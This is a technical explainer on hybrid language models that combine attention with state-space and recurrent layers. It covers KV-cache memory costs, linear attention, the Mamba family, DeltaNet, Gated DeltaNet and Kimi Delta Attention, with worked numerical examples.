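# Hybrid language models that combine attention with state-space and other recurrent layers

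## Why long texts are costly for transformers

A hybrid language model is a neural network that processes and generates text with two kinds of layer. Its attention layers store a separate record of every earlier piece of the text, while its recurrent layers summarize the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Most large language models are transformers, which have attention in every layer, so the memory they need and the computation required to search it grow with the text. Hybrids reduce both by replacing most of the attention layers with recurrent ones, and keep a few to retrieve exact details from earlier text. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 are all hybrids.

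### What a transformer layer does

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last layer's output to estimate the probability of each possible next token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each layer of a present-day language model has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

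The attention part moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The value is the content that a token can pass on, the key is the label under which other tokens find it, and the query is what the layer compares with those labels. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values of all tokens packed into the matrices Q, K and V:

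$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a single token, the layer takes the dot product of the token's query with every key, which gives one score per token, and divides each score by √d_k, where d_k is the key's width. The softmax exponentiates the scaled scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 4, 1 and 0, the first token's value gets about 94 percent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d_k because they suspected that wide vectors produce large dot products, which would leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

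A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads of width 64 in each layer.

The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In the original design, it expanded each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and compressed the result back to 512. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, attribute roughly two thirds of a typical model's parameters and arithmetic to the feed-forward part.

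A transformer stacks layers that share the same structure. Each part of a layer adds its output to its input, so the second layer computes its keys and values from vectors that already contain information about earlier tokens, the third layer builds on the second, and so on. Every layer therefore has its own keys and values for the whole text.

In a model that writes text, a mask prevents each token from accessing later ones, so a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Because these keys and values never change once computed, the model can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Attention that can access every earlier token individually is called full attention.

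### Prefill and decoding

A model answers a request in two phases. Prefill processes the whole input in parallel and fills the cache, and decoding then produces the output one token at a time.

During prefill, attention work grows with the square of the text's length. Each token is compared with itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2 comparisons in each head of each layer. That is about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens. Over that thousand-fold increase in length, attention work grows about a million-fold, while feed-forward work grows a thousand-fold.

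"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, puts the computation in an attention layer at the order of n²d, for n tokens and vectors of width d, against nd² for the recurrent layers then in use. Attention therefore needs less computation when n is smaller than d, which was true of most sentences in machine translation. It also processes all positions at once, whereas the recurrent networks of the time needed n sequential steps. Later recurrent layers removed much of that disadvantage, and they need less computation than attention on long texts, where n is now far larger than d. For example, Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has vectors of width 2,048 and a native limit of 262,144 tokens.

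Computing power limits prefill, while the speed of reading from memory limits decoding, as Patel and Singh explain. For each new token, every attention layer computes one query, compares it with all the stored keys, averages the stored values and appends one new key and value. This takes little arithmetic but requires reading a lot of data. When an operator serves many requests together, the requests can share each read of the model's weights, but each has its own cache, which must be read separately.

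When a transformer writes T tokens after a prompt of S tokens, it reads TS + T(T−1)/2 stored positions in total (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*). A model built like Llama 3.1 70B holds a cache of about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. If it then writes 32,000 tokens, it reads about 1.5 petabytes from that cache.

Timings of real models agree with the formula. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) found that time per output token rose linearly with context length in three models. They also found that reading the cached context took 68 percent of each decoding step for Llama 3.3 70B at about 93,000 tokens, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the models tested at about 1,000. They ran one request at a time, so the time spent reading the weights was not shared across requests. If anything, their figures therefore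 understate the cache's share on a busy server. Keeping the cache between requests does not speed up decoding. When they sent the same prompt twice, two of the models skipped more than 90 percent of the prefill time on the second run but decoded no faster.

### A worked example

Consider a transformer with 48 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads of width 128 and stores every number in 2 bytes. One token then needs

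2 (a key and a value) × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes per layer.

Across 48 layers, that comes to 196,608 bytes, or about 197 KB, per token. At one million tokens, the cache takes about 197 GB. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models have between 40 and 192 GB of fast memory each, according to Li and colleagues, so the cache for a single request would not fit on the largest of them, even without the model's weights. Decoding would also have to read all 197 GB again for each new token.

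The example already includes one common way to save memory. Early transformers gave every query head its own keys and values, whereas most recent ones let a group of query heads share them. In the table that Patel and Singh compiled, GPT-3, which lacks sharing, would need 618 GB of cache at 128,000 tokens (far more tokens than it could accept), compared with 350 GB for its weights. Llama 3 70B, with eight shared heads, needs 43 GB of cache, compared with 140 GB for its weights. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the cache further by storing keys and values in compressed form. These methods slow the cache's growth, but it still grows with every token.

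### Why the cost matters more now

These costs are not a serious problem for an ordinary chat. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. It found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 by late 2025, and the average output from about 150 to 400. In the worked example, the cache for a request of this size would take about 1.3 GB. The costs become a problem in two kinds of use that exceed these averages.

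Reasoning models write out long intermediate work before they answer, and by late 2025 they handled more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter. Qwen recommends allowing the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next 32,768 tokens of output for most queries and 81,920 for competition problems in mathematics and programming. In the worked example, 81,920 tokens add 16 GB to the cache, all of it during decoding, the phase that memory already limits. *AbridgeKV* (2026) proposes a way to compress this part of the cache because it grows in proportion to the amount of reasoning. On a server with many users, the caches can outgrow the accelerator's memory, and the server then has to interrupt, recompute or refuse work. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) calls this point the "reasoning cliff".

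The other is agents, models that work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a command line. Each step adds the tool's output to the history, and the next step reads all of it. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median step had about 119,000 tokens of history, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. A model with the dimensions of the worked example would need 23 GB to hold that history and would read about 5 TB to write the 214 tokens. Although providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price for stored history, it made up 59.5 percent of the estimated bill, compared with 11.2 percent for the output.

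Those sessions came from 43 developers doing mostly research work, so the exact figures may not carry over to other users. Other studies show a similar pattern. Vartziotis and colleagues analyzed ten weeks of one engineer's work and found that the stored history per turn grew from 70,000 tokens at the start of a session to 372,000 near its end. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports averages of 69,000 to 80,000 tokens, with maxima up to 166,000, for agents on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks.

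### The hybrid idea

Most layers in a hybrid model have no KV cache, which reduces the memory that long texts require. These layers are recurrent. Each head keeps one matrix, its recurrent state, and updates it at every token by a fixed rule. The remaining layers use full attention or, in some models, sparse attention, which reads only a selected part of the cache at each step. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, considers the ratio of recurrent to attention layers, such as 3:1, more informative than the label "hybrid". Hybrid models keep some attention layers because a matrix of fixed size cannot hold every earlier token as a separate entry, and some tasks require retrieving a specific one.

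In the worked example, a 3:1 ratio of recurrent to attention layers leaves attention in 12 of the 48 layers, which cuts the cache at one million tokens from 197 GB to about 49 GB. Suppose each of the other 36 layers has 32 recurrent states of 128 by 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Each layer's states then take 1,048,576 bytes, or about 1 MB, and all 36 layers take about 38 MB, regardless of the text's length. An attention layer's cache grows by 4,096 bytes per token, so it reaches the same size as a recurrent layer's states at 256 tokens. For shorter texts, the recurrent layer uses more memory than the attention layer it replaced.

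| Length of text | Attention in all 48 layers | Attention in 12, recurrent state in 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 20 MB | 43 MB |
| 256 tokens | 50 MB | 50 MB |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.0 GB | 0.53 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 19.7 GB | 5.0 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 197 GB | 49 GB |

On long texts, the 12 attention layers account for almost all of the remaining memory because the recurrent states are comparatively small. The memory saving therefore approaches a factor of four but does not exceed it. The saving in prefill compute has the same limit, since those 12 layers still do work that grows with the square of the text's length. A hybrid of this kind needs only a fraction of the memory and compute that a transformer needs on long texts, but its requirements grow with length in the same way.

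The example is close to a real model, Qwen3-Next. Qwen lists 48 layers for it, 12 with attention and 36 with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer with 32 value heads of width 128. The attention layers have two key-value heads of width 256, which halves the cache again, to about 25 GB at a million tokens.

Like many recent hybrids, Qwen3-Next also uses a mixture of experts, which is easy to confuse with the hybrid design because both reduce computation. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-Next has 512 experts per layer and activates 10, plus one that all tokens share, so each token uses 3 billion "active parameters" out of the model's 80 billion. This saves arithmetic, but Patel and Singh point out that all the experts must stay in memory. It also doesn't shrink the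 KV cache. In their table, Mixtral 8×7B, a mixture of experts, has the same size cache as the ordinary Mistral 7B.

If anything, a mixture of experts increases the cache's share of the memory read per token. A model with three billion active parameters at 2 bytes each reads 6 GB of weights per token when it serves a single request. The full-attention cache in the worked example passes 6 GB at about 30,000 tokens, and beyond that length the model reads more cache than weights. This may be part of the reason mixture-of-experts and hybrid designs so often appear together.

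### Where the evidence comes from

It is not publicly known whether leading closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are hybrids. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for model information, a category that includes size and architecture. Anthropic is not on that list, but Vartziotis and colleagues had to rely on outsiders' guesses about the size of Claude models to estimate their energy use.

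The evidence on hybrids therefore comes mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Even so, Raschka warns that comparing two finished models is weak evidence about the hybrid design itself, because the models also differ in training data, experts, numerical precision and software. For example, Qwen reports that the base version of Qwen3-Next processes text ten times as fast as the older Qwen3-32B on contexts beyond 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has attention in every layer, but it also uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion, so the tenfold figure combines the savings from both differences.

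## How state-space layers compress the past

What a recurrent layer retains of a text depends on the rule that updates its state. Two lines of research arrived at almost the same rule, one by removing the softmax from attention and the other by adapting equations that engineers use to describe physical systems.

### Attention without the softmax

An attention layer has to keep every key because of the softmax, which exponentiates the dot product of a query and a key. The result does not split into one factor for the query and another for the key, so the layer cannot combine the keys before it has the query. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) replaced the exponential with a weight that does split. They applied a simple function φ to each query and key and took the dot product of the results. Their φ adds one to positive numbers and exponentiates negative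 ones, which keeps every weight positive. Reproducing the softmax exactly would require a φ with infinitely many outputs.

Let q and k now stand for the transformed queries and keys. Leaving aside the division that makes the weights sum to one, the output for token t is

$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q_t$$

The first form compares the query with every key. The second multiplies each value by its own key, which gives one matrix per token, then adds up the matrices and applies the query last. Each new token only adds one term to the sum, so the layer can discard the individual keys and values and keep the running total S:

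$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t\,q_t$$

This is linear attention, and S is its recurrent state. Katharopoulos and colleagues also kept a running sum of the keys to normalize the attention weights. Mamba-2 drops that sum and normalizes the layer's output instead.

They reported generating very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer. However, they describe a transformer whose computation per new token grows with the square of the sequence length. With a KV cache, it grows only in proportion to the length, so the advantage over a present-day transformer would be much smaller.

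The new weights are also less selective. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 1 and 0, dividing the raw scores by their sum gives the first token 80 percent of the weight instead of 94 percent.

A more serious problem is that the rule only adds to S. Suppose keys have two entries and values are single numbers. The layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), so S is (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. It then stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), which adds (6, 8) to S, and the same query now returns 11.

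At most 128 keys of width 128 can be mutually perpendicular, and any further key overlaps with at least one of them. If keys point in random directions, the interference after n tokens is typically about √(n/128) times the size of a stored item, so it equals the item at 128 tokens and is ten times as large at 12,800. Training can produce keys that overlap less than random ones, but old content still never leaves the matrix. One remedy is to let old content fade, and another is the delta rule, which corrects what the state already returns for a key before storing the new value.

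### From physical systems to text

Fading comes naturally in the second line of research. A state-space model describes a system with an internal state h that changes in response to an input x and produces an output y:

$$h'(t)=A\,h(t)+B\,x(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,h(t)$$

A determines how the state evolves by itself, B how the input enters it, and C how the output depends on it. Time is continuous here, whereas text arrives one token at a time, so the equation needs a step size Δ. If the input stays constant during each step, the exact solution is

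$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad \bar A=e^{\Delta A},\qquad \bar B=(\Delta A)^{-1}(e^{\Delta A}-I)\,\Delta B$$

This conversion is called discretization. For a single-number state with A = −1 and Δ = 0.105, Ā is 0.90, so a tenth of the state decays at every step.

*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) made such systems practical as neural network layers. Its layer, S4, discretizes the system slightly differently, which gives almost the same Ā in the one-number example. S4 initializes A to a matrix that earlier work derived so that the state retains a compressed history of the input. In an earlier model, replacing a random A with this matrix raised accuracy from 60 to 98 percent on handwritten digits that the model received one pixel at a time.

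S4's parameters are the same at every step, which makes training fast. Unrolling the recurrence gives

$$y_t=C\bar B\,x_t+C\bar A\bar B\,x_{t-1}+C\bar A^2\bar B\,x_{t-2}+\dots$$

The weight on an earlier input depends only on its distance from the current position, so the layer computes a convolution, which standard methods can evaluate at all positions at once. Gu and colleagues' technical contribution was an efficient, numerically stable way to find the weights.

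S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a test of whether a model can detect a path connecting two points in an image of 16,384 pixels, fed in as one sequence. It reached 88 percent accuracy, while all earlier models had scored no better than chance. On ordinary text, it performed slightly worse than transformers.

### Letting the token set the parameters

A convolution weights tokens by distance alone. In text, however, any amount of irrelevant material can follow the token that matters. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, isolated this weakness with a task called selective copying. The input contains a few tokens to remember, at random positions among filler, and the model must reproduce them in order. A model with S4 layers scored 18.3 percent.

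They solved this by computing Δ, B and C from the current token, while keeping A a learned constant. This change alone raised accuracy to 97.0 percent, and the full Mamba architecture reached 99.8 percent. In a second task, the model had to recall which token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and still solved the task at about a million tokens, while no other method they tested worked beyond twice its training length. Both tasks require storing very little, so they test whether a layer can ignore filler but hardly test how much it can store.

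The step size does most of the work. In the simplest case, with a state of one number, A = −1 and B = 1, Gu and Dao prove that the update becomes

$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t$$

where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. A large Δ pushes g_t toward 1, which overwrites the state with the current input. A small Δ pushes it toward 0, and the state passes through almost unchanged. Recurrent networks had used gates of this form for decades, and the result derives them from the discretization of a continuous system.

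Mamba was also competitive on real text. The 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3 percent on a set of common-sense and reading tests, compared with 61.7 percent for Pythia-6.9B, a transformer more than twice its size trained on the same data. Stronger transformer recipes than Pythia's already existed, and in separate experiments with models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba matched one of them at predicting text.

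### One decay number per head

Mamba gives every entry of the state its own rate of decay. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024) introduced in *Transformers are SSMs*, uses a single number for a whole head. In the notation of linear attention, its update is

$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}+\gamma_t\,v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=S_t\,q_t$$

with α_t = exp(Δ_t A) and γ_t = Δ_t. The names differ between the two traditions, but the parts correspond: the state-space input x acts as the value, B as the key and C as the query. If α_t and γ_t are both 1, the rule is linear attention again.

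The effect of α compounds with each token. When α is 0.9, about half of an item's contribution to the state remains after seven tokens, and about 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰) remains after 50. When α is 0.99, about 60 percent remains after 50 tokens, and the contribution takes more than 500 tokens to fall to 0.5 percent.

Decay also limits interference. With random keys of width 128 and a constant α of 0.9, interference levels off at roughly a fifth of the strength of a fresh item, no matter how long the text is. An item from 50 tokens ago retains 0.5 percent of its original strength, which is far below the interference, so it is effectively lost.

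In practice α_t varies from token to token. Suppose 40 of those 50 tokens are filler with a decay of 0.999, and the other ten have a decay of 0.9. About a third of the item then survives. Because Δ_t sets both α_t and γ_t, a filler token with a small Δ_t also writes almost nothing to the state, while a token with a large Δ_t is written strongly and makes the existing state decay faster. The parameter A differs between heads, so one head can retain old content while another replaces its content quickly. But within a head everything fades at the same rate, so the layer cannot drop one item stored there while keeping the rest.

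### The same layer as masked attention

Dao and Gu showed that this recurrence is also a form of attention. Unrolling the update, with γ folded into the keys, gives

$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t}(\alpha_t\,\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{i+1})\,(k_i^{\top}q_t)\,v_i$$

Each earlier value has a weight, as in attention. The weight is the match between key and query, multiplied by all the decay that has taken place since that token. For the whole text at once,

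$$Y=(L\circ QK^{\top})\,V$$

where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and L contains the accumulated decay. With a constant α of 0.9 and three tokens,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.9&1&0\\0.81&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros are the usual mask that blocks access to later tokens. In linear attention, the remaining entries are all 1. Mamba-2 replaces them with discounts that depend on the content of the text between the two tokens. These discounts also give the layer information about position, which transformers usually have to add separately.

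The equality is exact, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests, as Dao and Gu acknowledge in a footnote. It does not extend to softmax attention, which has no recurrent form with a state of fixed size. It also excludes some state-space layers, such as the original Mamba, which has many separate decay rates and therefore no single mask L per head. Mamba-2 belongs to both the attention and state-space families. Dao and Gu also prove a partial converse. If masked attention without a softmax can run as a recurrence with bounded memory, its mask must have a particular low-rank structure. The matrix above is the simplest case of that structure.

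The result is useful because the same layer can be computed in two ways. The recurrence takes work proportional to the length of the text and suits decoding. The attention form takes work proportional to the square of the length, but it consists of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs perform very quickly.

### Training a sequential rule in parallel

During training, the whole text is available, and a GPU is efficient only if it can process many tokens at once. A recurrence seems to prevent this because each state depends on the one before. S4 avoided the problem by computing its recurrence as a convolution, but Mamba could not do the same because its parameters change at every token.

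It uses a parallel scan instead, as Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) had done in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* for a layer with fixed parameters. Each update multiplies the state by a number a and adds a term u. Two consecutive updates combine into one of the same kind:

$$a_2(a_1h+u_1)+u_2=(a_2a_1)\,h+(a_2u_1+u_2)$$

The GPU can therefore combine neighboring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 4,096 tokens, 12 rounds produce the final state, and about 12 more recover all the intermediate states. Gu and Dao also kept the states in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory and recomputed them when needed again during training, because moving them to and from main memory would have taken longer than the arithmetic.

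Mamba's scan does not use a GPU's matrix-multiplication units, which provide most of the chip's computing power. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication but only 67 trillion in other arithmetic, according to *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, a blog post by Mamba's developers. Larger states would have been too slow, so Mamba typically had only 16 state entries per channel.

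Mamba-2 combines its two forms. It cuts the text into chunks, for example of 64 tokens, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Within each chunk, it computes the outputs in the attention form, as if the chunk were the start of the text.
2. For each chunk, it computes the state that the chunk's own tokens would leave behind.
3. It passes these states from chunk to chunk with the recurrence, which gives the true state at every boundary.
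4. It adds the contribution of the earlier text to each chunk's outputs, using the state at the chunk's start.

The first, second and fourth steps consist mainly of matrix multiplications and can run on all the chunks at the same time. Only the third step, the recurrence, is sequential. A text of 8,192 tokens has 128 chunks, so the recurrence takes only 128 updates. The attention form would need a table of 67 million weights for the whole text, but the chunks together need about 524,000. For a fixed chunk size, the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text.

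Dao and Gu found that this method ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan, with states at least eight times as large. It was faster than FlashAttention-2, a highly optimized implementation of full attention, from about 2,000 tokens and six times as fast at 16,000.

The method depends on the single decay number, without which the attention form would not exist. To fill in L, the developers add the logarithms of the decays separately for every stretch of text, and they report that training breaks down immediately without such precautions. Computing one running product of the decays and dividing one entry by another fails because the products become too small. For example, 0.9 multiplied by itself a thousand times is too small for a standard 32-bit number. Taking logarithms and subtracting them is not accurate enough either.

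### What Mamba-3 changes

Faster training helped Mamba-2 displace its predecessor, and NVIDIA uses Mamba-2 in its Nemotron hybrids. But the simplification had a drawback. *Mamba-3 Part 1* describes Mamba-2 as a bet that training was the main bottleneck, and argues that reasoning models and agents have since made decoding more of a constraint. To decode each token, the GPU must read the whole state, but it performs only about 2.5 operations per byte. An H100 can perform almost 300 in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes to make better use of a state of the same size.

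The first concerns discretization. The code for Mamba and Mamba-2 never used the exact formula for B̄ but a shortcut, Δ_t B_t, and the developers concede in *Mamba-3 Part 2* that the combination was a heuristic. Lahoti and colleagues derive it as a crude approximation that looks only at the end of each step, and replace it with one that uses both ends:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,v_{t-1}k_{t-1}^{\top}+\gamma_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

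Here γ_t = λ_tΔ_t and β_t = (1−λ_t)Δ_tα_t, where λ_t is between 0 and 1 and is computed from the token. Setting λ_t to 1 gives Mamba-2. Each Mamba-3 update blends the current token with the previous one. Earlier Mamba layers did something similar with a separate short convolution before the recurrence, which Mamba-3 can omit. In a model with 440 million parameters, the new rule together with learned constants added to the keys and queries lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 16.68 to 15.72. Putting the convolution back raised it slightly, to 15.85. The gain probably doesn't come from greater numerical accuracy, because the approximation is more accurate only when λ_t stays near one half, and the model did better without that restriction.

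The second change makes the state complex-valued, so an update can rotate it as well as shrink it. Rotation helps with parity, the task of reporting whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A state that rotates 180 degrees at each 1 solves parity for strings of any length. Mamba-2 can only multiply its state by a positive number, so it can't flip the state back and forth. On a scale where guessing scores about zero, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. On arithmetic with brackets, they scored 87.8 and 0.9. A variant of Gated DeltaNet scored 93.5 on the arithmetic, so rotation is not the only way to track state. Rotation adds little computation because Mamba-3 can apply it to the keys and queries instead of the state, much as many transformers encode position.

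The third change uses the idle arithmetic units. Each token writes several key-value pairs to a head's state instead of one, and reads the state with several queries. With four pairs, the arithmetic per token roughly quadruples, but the state, which accounts for most of the memory traffic, stays the same size. This multi-input version takes up to twice as long to train.

Lahoti and colleagues compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The times below are for one decoding step of the recurrent layer on an H100, for 128 sequences at once.

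| Layer | Average accuracy on language tests | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 55.4% | not measured |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7% | 0.203 ms |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8% | 0.257 ms |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4% | 0.156 ms |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 57.6% | 0.179 ms |

The basic version of Mamba-3 had the highest average score among the single-input models at all four sizes tested, but its lead was small. The gain from the multi-input version is more convincing. Part of Mamba-3's speed advantage comes from better software, since the developers wrote its decoding code with lower-level tools than those used for the code they compared it with.

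In models of 440 million parameters, Mamba-3 predicted text at least as well as Mamba-2 while using a state half as large. Lahoti and colleagues equate this with half the latency for the multi-input version, but their timings show a drop of about a third, from 0.203 to 0.137 milliseconds. They also found that Mamba-3 on its own still retrieves details from earlier text less reliably than a transformer, and they expect layers of this kind to be used mostly in hybrids.

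## How the delta rule corrects stored information

Suppose a program sets a variable to 5 and later changes it to 9. A Mamba-2 layer that stores both values under the same key adds the 9 to whatever remains of the 5. It can clear the 5 faster only by making everything else in the head fade faster too. A layer that uses the delta rule removes the old value directly. It looks up what its state returns for the key and writes only the difference between that and the new value.

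### One step of error correction

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalization, to a design Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, in which one network learns to program the weights of another as the input arrives. In this view, the recurrent state is a small one-layer network whose weights change with every token. Linear attention changes them by plain addition, which the paper replaced with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960.

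For each token, the layer takes four steps:

1. It reads the value that the state currently returns for the token's key.
2. It subtracts this from the token's own value, which gives the error.
3. It multiplies the error by a write strength β, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token.
4. It adds the result to the state under the same key.

In the notation of the previous section,

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

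If β_t is 1, the new value replaces the old one; if it is 0.5, the key then retrieves the average of the two; and if it is 0, the state does not change. This holds only for keys of length one, so Gated DeltaNet and its successors rescale every key to that length. With a key of length 2 and β_t at 1, the correction would be four times too large, so the error would change sign and triple in size.

The rule is also one step of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The squared error ½‖Sk_t − v_t‖² has the gradient (Sk_t − v_t)k_t^⊤ with respect to S, and the layer moves S against this gradient with β_t as the learning rate. Linear attention follows from a different objective, −v_t^⊤Sk_t, whose gradient doesn't depend on S, so it writes just as strongly when the state already holds the right value. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*,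 Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer this as an intuitive reason why linear attention is worse at retrieving items from the text.

### Overwriting and interference in numbers

In a simple example, keys have two entries, values are single numbers, there is no decay, and β is always 1. The layer writes 5 and then 9 under the key (1, 0), then writes 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8).

| Write | State, linear attention | The key returns | State, delta rule | The key returns |
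|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 under (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| 9 under (1, 0) | (14, 0) | 14 | (9, 0) | 9 |
| 2 under (0.6, 0.8) | (15.2, 1.6) | 10.4 | (6.96, −2.72) | 2 |

At the second write, the delta rule reads 5 and adds only the missing 4. At the third, the new key overlaps with the old one, so the state returns 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 even though the layer has never used the new key. The error is 2 − 5.4 = −3.4, and adding −3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the state gives (6.96, −2.72). The new key now returns exactly 2, but the first key returns 6.96 instead of 9. With β at 1, the rule guarantees the correct value only for the key it has just written, and each correction changes the values returned for other keys in proportion to their overlap with that key.

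The matrix can hold both values here, since the state (9, −4.25) would return 9 for the first key and 2 for the second, but one correction per token doesn't reach that state. Writing the same two pairs again would reduce the first key's error from 2.04 to 0.73, and further repetitions would remove almost all of it, but most facts in a text appear only once or twice. The delta rule also doesn't increase the state's capacity. Once that capacity is exceeded, as Schlag and colleagues point out, a layer can keep only some items, and the delta rule lets it replace them individually.

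### Training the rule in parallel

The original training method processed tokens one at a time, because each token's correction depends on a state that contains all the previous corrections. Mamba-2's chunked method does not apply directly, because it requires what each token writes to be known in advance.

Yang and colleagues solved this by rewriting the state as an ordinary sum, S_t = Σ u_i k_i^⊤, in which each u_i is the correction that token i made. In the example, the corrections are 5, 4 and −3.4. Each can be found from the earlier ones and the overlaps between keys, without the state matrix:

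$$u_t=\beta_t\Big(v_t-\sum_{i<t}(k_i^{\top}k_t)\,u_i\Big)$$

For the third write, this gives 2 − 0.6 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −3.4, as before. During training, the layer needs to store one vector per token instead of one matrix.

The work of solving these equations for a whole text grows with the square of its length, so Yang and colleagues solve them within chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens. Each equation then gains a term that subtracts what the state at the start of the chunk returns for k_t. Numerical linear algebra provides a compact way to write products of the matrices I − β_t k_t k_t^⊤, which lets the GPU do most of this work for all chunks before computing their starting states. The layer then works like linear attention, with the corrections in place of the values.

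This made it practical to train DeltaNet, the linear attention layer with the delta rule, at a size comparable to that of other recurrent models. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, it predicted text better than Mamba and scored higher on language tests. Yang and colleagues also built two hybrids that outperformed strong transformers, one with attention over a window of recent tokens in every other layer and one with two full-attention layers.

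### Adding decay

The delta rule removes only what the current key addresses. When a text moves to a new subject, its new keys may never touch much of the old content, which stays in the state and interferes with whatever follows. *Gated DeltaNet* therefore adds the decay of Mamba-2. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) gives its update as a single formula, which is equivalent to two steps:

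$$\tilde S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1},\qquad S_t=\tilde S_t+\beta_t\,(v_t-\tilde S_t k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The first step shrinks the state, and the second applies the delta rule to what remains.

The layer computes the decay α_t and the write strength β_t from each token, and both lie between 0 and 1. It clears the head's whole state when α_t is near 0 and makes only the targeted correction when α_t is near 1.

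Suppose the layer in the example now writes 7 under (1, 0) with α at 0.9 and β at 1. Decay first shrinks the state from (6.96, −2.72) to (6.264, −2.448). The layer then reads 6.264 and adds 0.736, so the first key returns exactly 7. Decay weakens older content but not the item the layer is writing.

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced the layer and extended the parallel algorithm of Yang and colleagues to include decay. Because α_t is one number per head, multiplying it through the equations adds little computation. The paper reports that the layer associates keys with values better than Mamba-2 and clears memory more flexibly than DeltaNet.

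### A decay rate for every channel

Gated DeltaNet still fades everything in a head at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) of the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in *Kimi Linear*, replaces that rate with a separate one for each entry, or channel, of the key:

$$\tilde S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$$

Here α_t is a list of numbers, and Diag(α_t) multiplies each column of the state by its own number. The delta-rule correction that follows is the same as in Gated DeltaNet. For example, a state of (9, 3) holds 9 under (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1). Rates of 1 and 0.5 turn it into (9, 1.5), leaving the first item unchanged and halving the second. Gated DeltaNet could not fade the second item without also fading the first.

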